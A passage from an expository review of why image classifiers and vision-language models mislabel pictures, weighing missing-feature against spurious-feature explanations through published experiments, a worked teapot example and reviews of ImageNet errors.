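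| Canals and buildings, no gondola | 8 | 4 |
| US flags, no flagpole | 7 | 0 |

On the same pictures, removing the feature's points cut the number of wrong labels from 21 to 7. The experiment is small, but it is probably the paper's best evidence that those points determine the labels. The 70% error rate before the correction doesn't generalise, because the researchers chose three classes they already knew had the problem and tested a network with only 57% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

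### Confident labels from a few pixels

A person can name feeders and flags, but a classifier can also find strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that make no sense to a person. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) found confident labels based on such parts and called this overinterpretation in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*.

They blanked out pixels in CIFAR-10 images one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the probability of the label the network had originally given. They stopped when 5% of the pixels remained (about 51 of 1,024). They then tested the original networks on the remaining pixels and trained new networks on those pixels alone.

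| Network | Whole pictures | Chosen 5% | Random 5% | New network, trained and tested on chosen 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

The original networks were, on average, slightly more confident about the remnants than about the whole images. Four people who tried to classify 100 of these remnants got 19.2% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

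ImageNet gave similar results. An Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of a picture's pixels to reach 90% confidence. In one picture of a pizza, those pixels followed the edge of the plate and the table behind it. In a picture of a giant panda they included bamboo, and in a picture of a traffic light they showed sky. Another Inception v3, trained on only 10% of each picture's pixels, reached 71.4% accuracy on pictures reduced to 10% of their pixels in the same way, compared with about 77% for the original network on whole pictures.

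The original networks' accuracy on the chosen pixels is not very surprising, because the search kept exactly the pixels that preserved the network's answer. The new networks are better evidence, since they had to learn a pattern from the remnants and apply it to pictures they had never seen. But the first network's label guided the choice of pixels, and the positions of those pixels may reveal some of that label. The remnants also worked poorly on networks that had not trained on them. One ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own remnants correctly, while three other networks, including a second ResNet18, classified between 25.8% and 29.2% of them correctly.

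Most of the labels in these experiments were correct, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about mistakes. If scattered pixels can support a confident label, a classifier could label a teapot "vase" even when a person would see little resemblance and most of the picture doesn't look like a vase. The experiments also complicate the missing-features account, because a picture can lose 95% of its pixels and keep its label if the right ones remain.

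Carter and colleagues made one comparison between mislabelled and correctly labelled pictures. For each picture, they found the smallest set of pixels that kept the network's confidence above a given threshold. The sets were smaller for mislabelled pictures at every threshold they tried, even though the networks were less confident about those pictures, which should have made the sets larger. The researchers took this as a sign that small, meaningless patterns cause real errors.

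In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) later found the reverse. They looked for the smallest set of pixels that reproduced a classifier's original label, and in all 15 ImageNet classifiers they tested, mislabelled pictures needed more pixels than correctly labelled ones. With one ConvNeXt network, mislabelled pictures needed 12.2% of their pixels on average and correctly labelled ones 7.5%. With Inception V3, the figures were 27.1% and 23.1%.

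The two teams used different pictures and different networks, but their different definitions of "enough" may matter more. A picture can pass a 99% threshold only if the network was that confident to begin with, so at that threshold Carter and colleagues compared confident mistakes with confident successes. Kelly and colleagues required only that the same label come first, so they also included near ties. Perhaps confident mistakes come from compact patterns that belong to another class, while uncertain ones come from weak evidence spread over the picture. Nobody has tested this on a single set of photographs, and the 500 labelled photographs that Kelly and colleagues used contain only 50 to 100 mistakes per classifier.

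### False alarms in vision-language models

The classifiers in Spurious ImageNet date from 2023 or earlier, but newer models that combine vision and language make similar errors. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched a web image collection for photographs in which such a model reports an object that isn't there. They asked three models about 380 kinds of object and used a separate object detector to check that the object was absent. They found more than 950,000 such photographs, in over 19,000 groups of similar pictures.

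Some of the associations are easy to understand, such as sheet music with a cello, or a mountainside with the ptarmigan, a bird that lives there. Others are odd, such as when one model labeled pictures of beads as leopards, perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern. As with Spurious ImageNet, the collection includes only photographs that a model got wrong, so the total reflects the size of the search, not the error rate.

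Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, avoided this problem by making the pictures in matched sets. The November study concerns false alarms on construction sites. Two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, had to judge whether a worker was dangerously close to an excavator and answer "hazard" or "safe". Zhou cut a worker out of a photograph, filled in the gap, and pasted the same worker back close to the machine in one version and well clear of it in another. 355 pairs passed a visual check, each with a third version that had no worker.

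| The same 355 scenes | Qwen answers "hazard" | InternVL answers "hazard" |
|---|---|---|
| No worker | 11% | 100% |
| Worker far from the excavator | 76% | 100% |
| Worker close to the excavator | 85% | 100% |

Distance made little difference to Qwen's false alarms, which it still raised for 66% of the most distant quarter of workers. Zhou measured the effects more finely using the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. In Qwen, adding a distant worker moved this gap 1.48 points towards "hazard", and bringing the worker close moved it only 0.62 further. In InternVL, the figures were 3.26 and 1.03. The worker's presence thus had 2.4 times the effect of the worker's position in Qwen and 3.2 times in InternVL, although only the position makes the scene dangerous.

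The information that should have produced "safe" had reached the later stages of the networks, but the combination of worker and excavator outweighed it, so lost evidence does not explain these errors well. A simple classifier that Zhou trained on the models' internal features could tell near scenes from far ones with an AUC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. The models' own answer scores had AUCs of only 0.68 and 0.63. Qwen did no better on unedited photographs. It answered "safe" for 8 of 70 that showed both a worker and an excavator with no breach of the distance rule.

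The two models don't support the account equally, though. Adding the worker changes Qwen's output to "hazard". InternVL outputs "hazard" even without a worker in the image, so its false alarms must have another cause, probably the excavator combined with a question that mentions danger. The task also requires judging how objects are arranged rather than naming one, and a language model's learned associations with excavators may contribute as much as anything in the picture.

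### When the true class is in the picture

ImageNet has no class for feeders, so the label a classifier gives a photo that shows only a feeder can't count against the missing-features account. Testing one account against the other requires a photo of something that belongs to one of the classifier's classes but that the classifier assigns to a different one.

The bees on the feeder meet that condition. Neuhaus and colleagues describe the feeder as strong enough to override the bee, which fits the shared-features account. But a bee is small next to a feeder, and the bee's score may have been low from the start. In that case, the feeder only had to exceed a low score to produce the same label.

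SpuFix could narrow this down but not settle it. If the classifier chose "bee" once the feeder's points were removed, those points were necessary for the mistake, but they might not have been sufficient. Removing the faint painted pattern from the teapot with the half-covered spout would also restore the label "teapot", even though the cloth over the spout contributed just as much to the mistake.

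A more direct approach is to add a feature to a picture that the classifier already labels correctly. Neuhaus and colleagues did this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which they steered to add a spurious feature to an existing photograph while changing little else. Adding graffiti changed the label to "freight car", and adding a water jet changed it to "fireboat", though neither vehicle was visible. These are only a few examples, and the steering was also designed to raise the probability of the target class directly, so some of the effect may have come from changes other than the visible graffiti or water.

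*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports a larger experiment with birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. A ResNet-50 learned to tell water birds from land birds in pictures where the background matched the bird 95% of the time and a stock-photo watermark appeared with one class 90% of the time. It scored 98.9% on new pictures with the same pattern, but 66.5% on the worst-scoring combination of bird, background and watermark, although the whole bird was visible. The drop is consistent with the shared-features account but doesn't establish it. With only two classes, putting a water bird on land both adds the wrong background and removes the right one, and the accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two effects.

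Carton is one of ImageNet's thousand classes, and many of its training photographs have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues put a similar translucent watermark on every validation photograph, leaving the original object visible. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

Most of the mislabelled photographs were not labelled "carton", which suggests that the watermark did not act only as evidence for that class. The probability of "carton" rose by 7.56 percentage points, a little over a quarter of the 26.7 points of accuracy that the network lost. Across all 19 models in the comparison, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and the probability of "carton" rose by an average of 1.74. One version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, lost 4.4 points of accuracy, while the probability of "carton"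 rose by 0.01.

Some of the remainder probably went to other classes that respond to the same marks. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random Chinese characters to 998 ImageNet photographs and recorded every class's logit in 20 networks. The logits for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also tended to rise, and in one network, GoogLeNet, as many as 285 classes were sensitive to the characters. The logits of some classes reliably fell. This complicates both accounts, because adding something to a picture can apparently lower the true class's score. The watermark that Li and colleagues used also lies across the centre of the photo, where the object usually is, so it may obscure some of the features that networks use to recognise the true class.

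The same watermark also affects how well the network recognises real cartons. The ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the carton photographs in the validation set, none of which has the watermark. When Li and colleagues added it, the figure rose by 40 percentage points. The network had learned to treat the watermark as evidence of a carton, so it missed many cartons without it and labelled some other watermarked photographs, including one of a goldfish, as cartons.

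## Experiments that could tell the two accounts apart

An edit like Li and colleagues' watermark can both add evidence for one class and hide evidence for another. A better experiment would change the two kinds of evidence separately, after researchers had worked out what each account predicts. Two classes are too few to distinguish those predictions, because the covered teapot and the painted teapot had the same margin and probability.

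### Adding a third class

Suppose the classifier's list also includes "lamp", which scores 1.8 on all three photos because neither the cloth nor the paint affects the features that determine its score.

| Photo | Teapot logit | Vase logit | Lamp logit | Probability of "vase" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear teapot | 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 5% |
| Spout and handle covered | 1.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 41% |
| Vase-like pattern painted on | 5 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 61% |

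The margin is still −0.5 in both altered photos, but the probabilities now differ. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(vase) shows why:

p(vase) = 1 / (1 + exp(teapot − vase) + exp(lamp − vase))

The teapot term is 0.61 in both photos. The lamp term is 0.82 for the covered teapot, because lamp is close behind vase, and 0.02 for the painted one, because lamp is far behind. With ten classes like lamp instead of one, "vase" would get 10% for the covered teapot and 54% for the painted one. So for the same margin, the missing-features account predicts that mistakes will be less confident than the shared-features account predicts.

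This test is weak on its own. The classifier labeled the hammerhead shark with its head hidden a great white with 88% confidence, although nothing had been added to the photo, and a faint painted pattern might give the wrong class only a narrow lead. The rank of the true class gives a little more information. Teapot ranks third in the covered photo, behind lamp, but second in the painted one, where it gets 37% and lamp gets 1.5%.

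The accounts also differ on how concentrated the wrong labels should be. In the covered photo, vase scores only 0.2 higher than lamp, so the classifier could easily label a slightly different teapot as a lamp. If someone covered the spouts of a hundred different teapots, the wrong labels should scatter over several classes. If someone instead painted the vase pattern on them, the classifier should label nearly all of them as vases.

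Counting the labels for a single true class can mislead, because a hundred hammerheads with hidden heads might all be labeled great whites. Making the same edit to pictures from many classes is more informative. If painted teapots, jugs and lamps are all labeled vases, the paint is probably evidence for "vase".

The best way to tell the accounts apart is to repair the photos and see which repairs correct the label. Removing the paint from the painted photo lowers the vase score back to 2, so teapot wins with 5. The covered photo has no paint to remove, so suppose an editor could erase whatever produces its vase score of 2 without changing the other scores. The vase score would drop to 0, but the label would still be wrong, because lamp would win by 1.8 to 1.5. Uncovering the spout and handle would fix the covered photo but not the painted one, where they were already visible.

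If lamp had not been on the list, erasing the vase evidence would have corrected the label on the covered photo too, since teapot would have won by 1.5 to 0. An experimenter could then have wrongly blamed the vase evidence for the error. Real classifiers have long lists, which makes this test stricter.

### Which score moved?

With only two classes, the probabilities could not show whether teapot's score had fallen or vase's had risen. A third class doesn't change that. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, give a short proof for any number of classes. Add any number t to every logit, and softmax becomes

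exp(zₖ + t) / Σ exp(zⱼ + t) = exp(t) exp(zₖ) / (exp(t) Σ exp(zⱼ)) = pₖ

because exp(t) cancels. The number can even differ from picture to picture, as long as every class gets the same amount. With 3.5 added to the covered photo alone, teapot would score the same as in the clear photo, and vase and lamp would each have risen by 3.5.

Lerma and Lucas misled Grad-CAM, a common tool for explaining labels. It produces a heatmap of the regions that most influence a class's score. They altered VGG19, an ImageNet network, to add the same amount to every logit, which left the probabilities unchanged. The amount depended only on features in the top left corner of the image. Heatmaps computed from the logits moved from a soccer ball to that corner, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities stayed on the ball. Further training wouldn't undo the change, because the training penalty depends only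 on the probabilities.

Using the probabilities avoids that problem but doesn't show which score changed. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that a Grad-CAM heatmap computed from a probability is a weighted sum of differences between that class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes. A region that raises the "vase" score and a region that lowers the "teapot" score can therefore look the same in the heatmap.

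One solution is to measure each logit relative to that of a reference class, since adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the differences between them. Relative to lamp, teapot falls from 3.2 in the clear photo to −0.3 in the covered one, while vase stays at 0.2. In the painted photo, teapot stays at 3.2 and vase rises to 3.7. But the comparison works only if the edit doesn't affect lamp, and a painted pattern might well look like a lampshade. With a thousand classes, it would be safer to check that teapot falls, or vase rises, relative to nearly all the others.

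Even with a good reference class, the logits can't always show what happened to the features. Suppose the spout-and-handle feature had a weight of 1.75 for teapot and −1.75 for vase, with everything else adjusted so that the clear photo kept its scores. Covering the spout and handle would then give teapot 3.25, vase 3.75 and lamp 1.8. The half-covered, faintly painted teapot from the original example has the same three logits, even though it has a pattern that doesn't belong on a teapot and the first photo only lacks features. Researchers have to look inside the network or edit the picture to tell the two cases apart.

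### Removing, adding and repairing

The full experiment has two parts. In the first, researchers take pictures that the classifier labels correctly and remove features of the true class, add features of another class, do both, or do neither. The teapot would give these results, using the original weights:

| Edit | Teapot | Vase | Lamp | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 3 | teapot |
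| Remove teapot features | 1.5 | 2 | 1.8 | −0.5 | vase |
| Add vase features | 5 | 5.5 | 1.8 | −0.5 | vase |
| Both | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.8 | −4 | vase |
| Both, at half strength | 3.25 | 3.75 | 1.8 | −0.5 | vase |

The "both" row tests whether the effects add up. Here each edit lowers the margin by 3.5, and the two together lower it by 7. In a real network, the layers before the scoring step can make the combined effect larger or smaller, for instance if the network responds to the pattern only when no spout is visible. The half-strength row is included because either edit at that strength would have left the label unchanged. Experiments on shape and texture, covered later, similarly compare removing a cue with adding a conflicting one.

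This part shows which edits can cause mistakes, but a classifier might be easy to fool with painted patterns that real teapots almost never have. The second part therefore starts with pictures that the classifier already mislabels and tries each repair separately. In the table below, erasing the vase evidence means removing the pattern or, if there is none, whatever gave vase its 2 points.

| Mislabelled photo | Restore teapot features | Erase vase evidence | Do both |
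|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | teapot | lamp | teapot |
| Painted | vase | teapot | teapot |
| Half covered, faintly painted | teapot | teapot | teapot |
| Fully covered and fully painted | vase | vase | teapot |

If only restoring the missing features corrects the label, the result favours the missing-features account. If only erasing the shared features corrects it, the result favours the shared-features account. If either repair is enough by itself, both changes were necessary for the mistake, and if neither is enough by itself, each change was sufficient to cause it.

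The restoration has to stop when the teapot score reaches that of an ordinary, clear teapot. Without that limit it would always succeed, because a teapot with two spouts could score 8.5, which is also higher than the score produced by the paint.

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, come closest to this repair test, and they set a similar limit. They gave a network pictures with and without a concept, such as stripes or snow, and found the direction in its features that separated the two groups. They tried 170 concepts, and 168 worked well enough to use. For a mislabelled picture, their method searches for a small set of concepts to add or remove that restores the right label. It can't add a concept the picture already has, remove one it lacks, or add more of a concept than the example pictures contained.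 When a network labelled a zebra as an African hunting dog, the method suggested adding stripes and removing polka dots or "dogness".

The method was tested on 20 networks trained to have known flaws. For example, one network's training pictures showed dogs only in snow, and it mislabelled dogs without it. On average, the planted concept was among the method's top three suggestions for 95% of the mistakes, compared with 4% for a network without the flaw. These were missing-features mistakes by design, since the test pictures lacked something the network relied on.

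In another test, a network trained to recognise collapsed lungs from frontal chest X-rays made mistakes on side views. For all 150 mistakes in the sample, the concept most strongly suggested for removal was "lateral view". Removing a concept would suggest a shared-features mistake, but the same change could be described as adding "frontal view". Whether a feature counts as missing or present can therefore depend on how the researchers name their concepts.

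The method also combines additions and removals in one repair, so its results don't show whether either alone would have been enough. Running it once with only additions and once with only removals would test this.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) includes an example that shows why the separate trials matter. A network correctly labels a photo "driveway" with 69% confidence. Removing a concept from the network's features didn't change the label. Adding another concept afterwards changed it to an apartment building with 22% confidence in one trial and to a runway with 57% in the other. Because each addition followed a removal that may already have weakened "driveway", these results don't show whether the addition alone would have changed the label. The 22% result also illustrates that a mistake caused by an added feature need not be confident.

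Sometimes the two repairs are hard to separate even in principle. *CoLa-DCE* (2024) uses an image generator to alter mislabelled pictures until the classifier gets them right. In one example, a network had labelled a brambling, a kind of finch, as a junco. The corrected picture needed an orange chest, different feathers and a blue-grey head that looked less like a junco's. Repainting the head removes junco features and adds brambling features in the same pixels.

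*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) partly solves this by comparing the network's feature maps before and after such a correction. Regions that weaken had supported the wrong class, and regions that strengthen support the right one. Researchers would still have to apply each of these two groups of changes alone to see whether it would have fixed the label.

### What else an edit changes

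All of this assumes that an edit does what the experimenter intended. Removing something from a picture is difficult because an ordinary image network requires a value for every pixel, so whatever the experimenter uses to fill the gap becomes part of the picture.

A mask that exactly covers an object keeps its outline, so a black patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks a lot like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this by covering objects exactly, then cutting the same mask into four pieces and moving them to opposite corners. The broken mask covers the same area without the outline, but it also uncovers parts of the object, so they compared the gap between the two conditions across several ways of filling the masked area. Plain black or grey revealed more about the object's shape than a method designed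 to ignore the masked area, especially for sunglasses and obelisks. When the outline remains, the experiment understates the importance of missing features, because the classifier can still recognise the object by its shape.

A mask can reveal the class even without a recognisable outline. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that if objects of one class tend to be on the left and those of another on the right, a network retrained on the masked pictures can learn the class from the position of the masked area.

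The opposite error occurs when the patch itself resembles another class, so that an experiment meant to remove evidence adds some. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50's labels shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The model labelled a flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. The label often changed even when the squares covered unimportant parts of the picture.

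Balasubramanian and Feizi hid 16-by-16-pixel squares of each image, either at random or starting with the most important ones, and averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy over all amounts of hiding. One of their methods of hiding squares, layer masking, excludes the hidden area from the calculation at each layer and fills in its edges from neighbouring values.

| How they hid the squares | Accuracy, random squares | Accuracy, most important first | Spread of labels, random squares |
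|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 2.57 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 3.29 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 5.65 |

Hiding random parts of the picture with black or grey squares did more damage than hiding the most important parts, which is the opposite of what we would expect if lost evidence were the cause. The paper's explanation is that scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, whereas the important squares tend to form a single blob. With layer masking, hiding the most important parts did more damage, as expected. The last column shows the entropy of the labels, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over the classes. The low entropy for black squares supports the shared-features account only in a sense, because the experimenter added the shared feature to the images.

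The colour of the patch can matter too. When the patches were black, the network often labelled prairie grouse as black grouse, and bee-eaters as kites or vultures.

Parts of a picture can be removed more cleanly with vision transformers, because they divide the picture into patches and can leave some out. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer's label usually stayed the same or changed to a related one. Training a network on pictures with holes also helps, but the experiment then tests a different network. Filling the hole with an image generator looks more natural, but as Balasubramanian and Feizi note, the generator may replace a dog's missing snout with another snout.

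Any edit can also make a picture unfamiliar, and Kang and colleagues found that the evidence from unfamiliar pictures tends to weaken as it passes through a network. An added pattern could therefore lower the teapot score even if it covers nothing important. Controls can detect much of this effect, as they do in experiments with human viewers. One control is to use the same software to replace the spout with an identical one, which should not affect the result. Another is to paint on a pattern that belongs to lamps. If the vase pattern produces vase labels and the lamp pattern produces lamp labels, the specific features are responsible. If both produce the same scattered labels, the editing itself is probably responsible.

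### Measuring missing and conflicting evidence

Some researchers have tried to measure the two kinds of evidence without editing the picture. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) compares a network that has 50 units of evidence for each of three classes with one that has a single unit for each. Both give every class a probability of one third, so the probabilities can't distinguish the two cases. The paper calls the conflict in the 50-50-50 case dissonance and the lack of evidence in the 1-1-1 case vacuity.

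Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance*, built a network that reports similar quantities for each picture. It replaces softmax with a separate plausibility for each class, between 0 and 1, so several classes can be plausible at once or none at all. Ignorance is the product of all the implausibilities:

ignorance = (1 − pl₁)(1 − pl₂) … (1 − plₘ)

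The belief in a single class is its plausibility times the implausibilities of all the others. Subtracting ignorance and these beliefs from 1 leaves confusion, which is evidence that two or more classes share.

Suppose the covered photo has plausibilities of 0.2 for teapot, 0.3 for vase and 0.25 for lamp. Ignorance is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.42, and confusion is about 0.16. If the painted photo's plausibilities for the same classes are 0.8, 0.85 and 0.1, ignorance is 0.03 and confusion is 0.71. Adding a constant to every score would change these values but not the softmax probabilities, so the network's output can include a difference that softmax removes.

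Fan and colleagues then tested whether confusion could identify the true class when the network was wrong. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, confusion with the predicted class scored 89.5 on CIFAR-10 and 97.6 on a low-resolution version of ImageNet, while differences between ordinary softmax probabilities scored 63.4 and 58.2. For example, a horse that the network labelled "dog" had high confusion between dog and horse. Ignorance was better than earlier methods at detecting pictures from unknown classes.

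These results suggest that the network often finds evidence for the true class even when it chooses another, as the shared-features account predicts. But the score measures ranking, so the true class could rank first even if all the confusion values were small. Training also pushes the network to keep the true class plausible whenever it isn't ignorant. High confusion can also arise without an added feature. The hammerhead with its head hidden would show high confusion between two sharks because a feature is missing. The researchers report that the size of both measures varies with the network and the dataset, so no general cut-off separates the two kinds of mistake.

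Vacuity and dissonance can both be high in the same image. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) maps the two across an image, and its example, a brain scan for Alzheimer's disease, has a dissonance of 0.71 and a vacuity of 0.37. Such a map can help researchers choose where to try each repair, but it can't show which one would work.

Another approach is to add up the evidence for and against a label. *Signed Evidence Flow* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) defines conflict as twice the smaller total divided by the sum of both. In the choice between vase and teapot, vase leads by 0.5 points in both the covered photo and the painted one. In the covered photo, vase has 0.5 points for it and none against, so conflict is 0. In the painted photo, it has 4 points for it and 3.5 against, from the spout and handle, so conflict is 7 / 7.5, or 0.93. Conflict differs even between the two photos with identical logits.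 It is 0 for the photo that only lacks features and 0.88 for the half-covered, faintly painted one.

That works because the calculation treats a missing spout as no evidence. If the image were compared with an average teapot instead, the missing spout would be evidence for "vase", and the numbers would change. Opoku and Banahene tested the measure mostly on tables of data such as credit records. Errors were often more common when conflict was high, but in some financial tasks the low-conflict predictions were riskier.

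*Image Classification with Consistent Supporting Evidence* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that grades fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). As evidence, the network also reports seven findings, such as septal lines, that radiologists associate with particular grades. Evidence is incompatible if a finding belongs to a more severe grade than the one the network chose. It is insufficient if no finding directly supports the chosen grade. For example, septal lines alone would be insufficient evidence for a "severe" grade because they indicate a moderate case.

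An ordinary version of the network reported 0.51 incompatible findings per image and lacked direct support in about 5% of cases. Penalising either problem alone during training made the other worse, because reporting fewer findings reduces both contradictions and support. Penalising both strongly reduced these figures to 0.11 and 2%, while grading accuracy fell from 52% to 50%.

The named findings make these measures easy to check, but experts have to supply the list, and no such list exists for classes like teapots. The network also outputs its grade and findings separately, so the findings may not have determined the grade. The retrained network gave consistent findings even for some X-rays that it graded wrongly. Most importantly, "insufficient" here means too little evidence for the label the network chose, while the missing-features account is about too little evidence for the true label.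 Recomputing the measure with the correct grades would bring it closer to testing that account.

The pixel sets that Kelly and colleagues measured have a similar limitation. The sets were larger for mislabelled pictures, which fits the missing-features account if larger sets mean that many mistakes rest on weak, scattered evidence. But the difference was only 2.6% of the picture's area after allowing for differences between the classifiers, and some of the "mistakes" may be errors in ImageNet's labels. The tool also adds pixels to a blank background until the classifier gives its original label again, and that background may affect some classifiers more than others.

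The sets also show which pixels were enough for the wrong label, but little about the right one. Kelly and colleagues describe a grey fox that all the best networks labelled "hyena". The pixels that were enough for "hyena" were in the middle and rear of the body and did not include the fox's distinctive tail. The networks may have failed to detect the tail, or detected it but found stronger evidence for a hyena.

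*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) describes how to find pixels that are also necessary, meaning that the label changes when they are hidden. Hiding those pixels in the fox picture would be a version of the erasing repair. If the label became "grey fox", the hyena-like pixels were outweighing evidence for the fox. If it became a third animal, as the covered teapot's label became "lamp", evidence for the fox was probably too weak from the start, unless the hidden pixels had supported the fox too.

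## What reviews of real mistakes show

Finding out which cause is more common in ordinary photographs would require running the repair test on a large sample of real mistakes, and nobody seems to have done that. The closest substitutes are reviews in which researchers sorted classifiers' mistakes by what seemed to have gone wrong. The main reviews used ImageNet, whose official labels are themselves often wrong.

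### Errors in the labels

Each ImageNet photograph has a single label, which usually comes from the search term used to find the photograph, even if the picture also shows other things. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 photographs in the validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the thousand classes. A third of the photographs have more than one correct label. One labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a sweatshirt, so a classifier that correctly answers "desk" is marked wrong.

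Even careful relabelling leaves errors. In their earlier study of 625 classes, Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to recheck difficult photographs where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels. The annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer for about half of them, alone or alongside their own.

Wrong labels matter more as classifiers improve. Judged by the new labels, EVA-02, the most accurate network that Volkov and colleagues tested, correctly classifies 91.4% of the photographs that have a valid class. The annotators had rejected the original label of fewer than 9% of these photographs, but the published figures imply that this group contains about two thirds of EVA-02's errors. In at least half of those errors, the network gave the label that the annotators had rejected.

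EVA-02 probably learned some of these answers from similar errors in its training labels. If enough suspension bridges are labeled "pier", their features start to count as evidence for "pier". That fits the definition of a shared-features mistake, but the labels are the cause. GPT-5.4, a multimodal model that depends much less on ImageNet's labels, makes only about a fifth of its errors on these photographs. Reviews of mistakes on the same photographs can therefore give different results depending on how the classifier was trained.

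### Five reviewers and 676 apparent mistakes

The most careful human review, *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), examined every apparent mistake that one large vision transformer, ViT-3B, made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. Earlier researchers had listed several acceptable labels for many of these photographs, but 676 of the model's answers were not on the lists.

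The five researchers acted as the panel. Their review tool showed each photograph with the network's answer, its probability and the accepted labels, and let them look through other photographs of any class to see what it covered. They set aside 298 of the 676 cases because the network was right, the answer was unclear or the original label was faulty. In one of these, the network had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, identified the city, and found that taxis there were the same model with the same style of licence plate.

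They sorted the remaining 378 mistakes into four categories:

| Category | Example | Mistakes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike classes | A wall clock labelled "sundial" | 242 | 64.0% |
| Lookalike of something outside the class list | A chinchilla, in a photo whose correct label is "syringe", labelled "hamster" | 54 | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation | A desk with a monitor and mouse labelled "desktop computer" | 52 | 13.8% |
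| Non-prototypical example | An unusual stove labelled "hamper" | 30 | 7.9% |

The proportions were fairly similar in two other samples. The panel reviewed the 249 mistakes of a second network, Greedy Soups, and 53 of ViT-3B's mistakes on ImageNetV2, a later set of photographs collected in much the same way. Across all three samples, spurious correlations made up 12.9% to 15.1% of the mistakes, and non-prototypical examples made up 7.6% to 9.4%. The differences were not statistically significant.

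About 40% of ViT-3B's mistakes were "major", meaning that a person who knew the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. Many of the others confused classes that most people couldn't tell apart, such as the kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees, two large white dogs.

To understand the spurious correlations better, the researchers took some of the mislabelled pictures and looked up the ten training photographs most similar to each, measuring similarity with the features the network had before it trained on ImageNet. For a picture wrongly labelled "dishwasher", eight of the ten showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. The network could easily have learned to treat piles of dishes as evidence for "dishwasher", as other networks did with feeders and "hummingbird".

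Another example is harder to attribute to one account. The network labelled a hammer "shovel", and the ten most similar training photographs all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. The hammer was standing upright outdoors too, unlike every other hammer in the validation set. So the picture had a setting that the network associated with shovels and lacked the usual setting of a hammer. The panel counted the mistake as a spurious correlation. Laying the hammer on a workbench would probably correct the label, but it would remove the shovel setting and supply the hammer setting at the same time.

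Most pairs of confused classes occurred only once or twice, and the two most common, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri, occurred five times each. The missing-features account predicts such scattered errors when many pictures lose the same kind of evidence. But with only about 20 photographs per class, even a feature that reliably caused errors could have caused only a few.

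### Sorting mistakes by program

A panel can't review the mistakes of hundreds of networks. Peychev, Müller and colleagues wrote a program that assigns mistakes to the panel's four categories and ran it on 962 networks (*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, 2024). The program tries the explanations from mildest to most severe and stops at the first that fits.

The program begins by accepting answers that are not really wrong. "Tusker" is acceptable for an African elephant, because the class covers any animal with tusks, and "barn" is acceptable for a photo of an ox that also shows a barn. For this step, the program uses the label lists that Vasudevan and colleagues had corrected.

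The next check is for lookalike classes. The researchers had sorted ImageNet's classes by hand into 161 groups whose members an untrained person might reasonably confuse, such as brass instruments. A French horn labelled "cornet" therefore counts as a lookalike mistake, even if the horn in that picture doesn't look like a cornet.

To find mistakes where the pictured object has no ImageNet class but resembles something that does, the program retrieves the ten most similar training photographs. If any of them belongs to the same set as the network's answer, the program uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, to choose among related names, some of which are not ImageNet classes. If CLIP picks a name that is not a class, the mistake goes into this category. For example, a network labelled a butterflyfish on a coral reef "rock beauty", a similar fish that does have a class.

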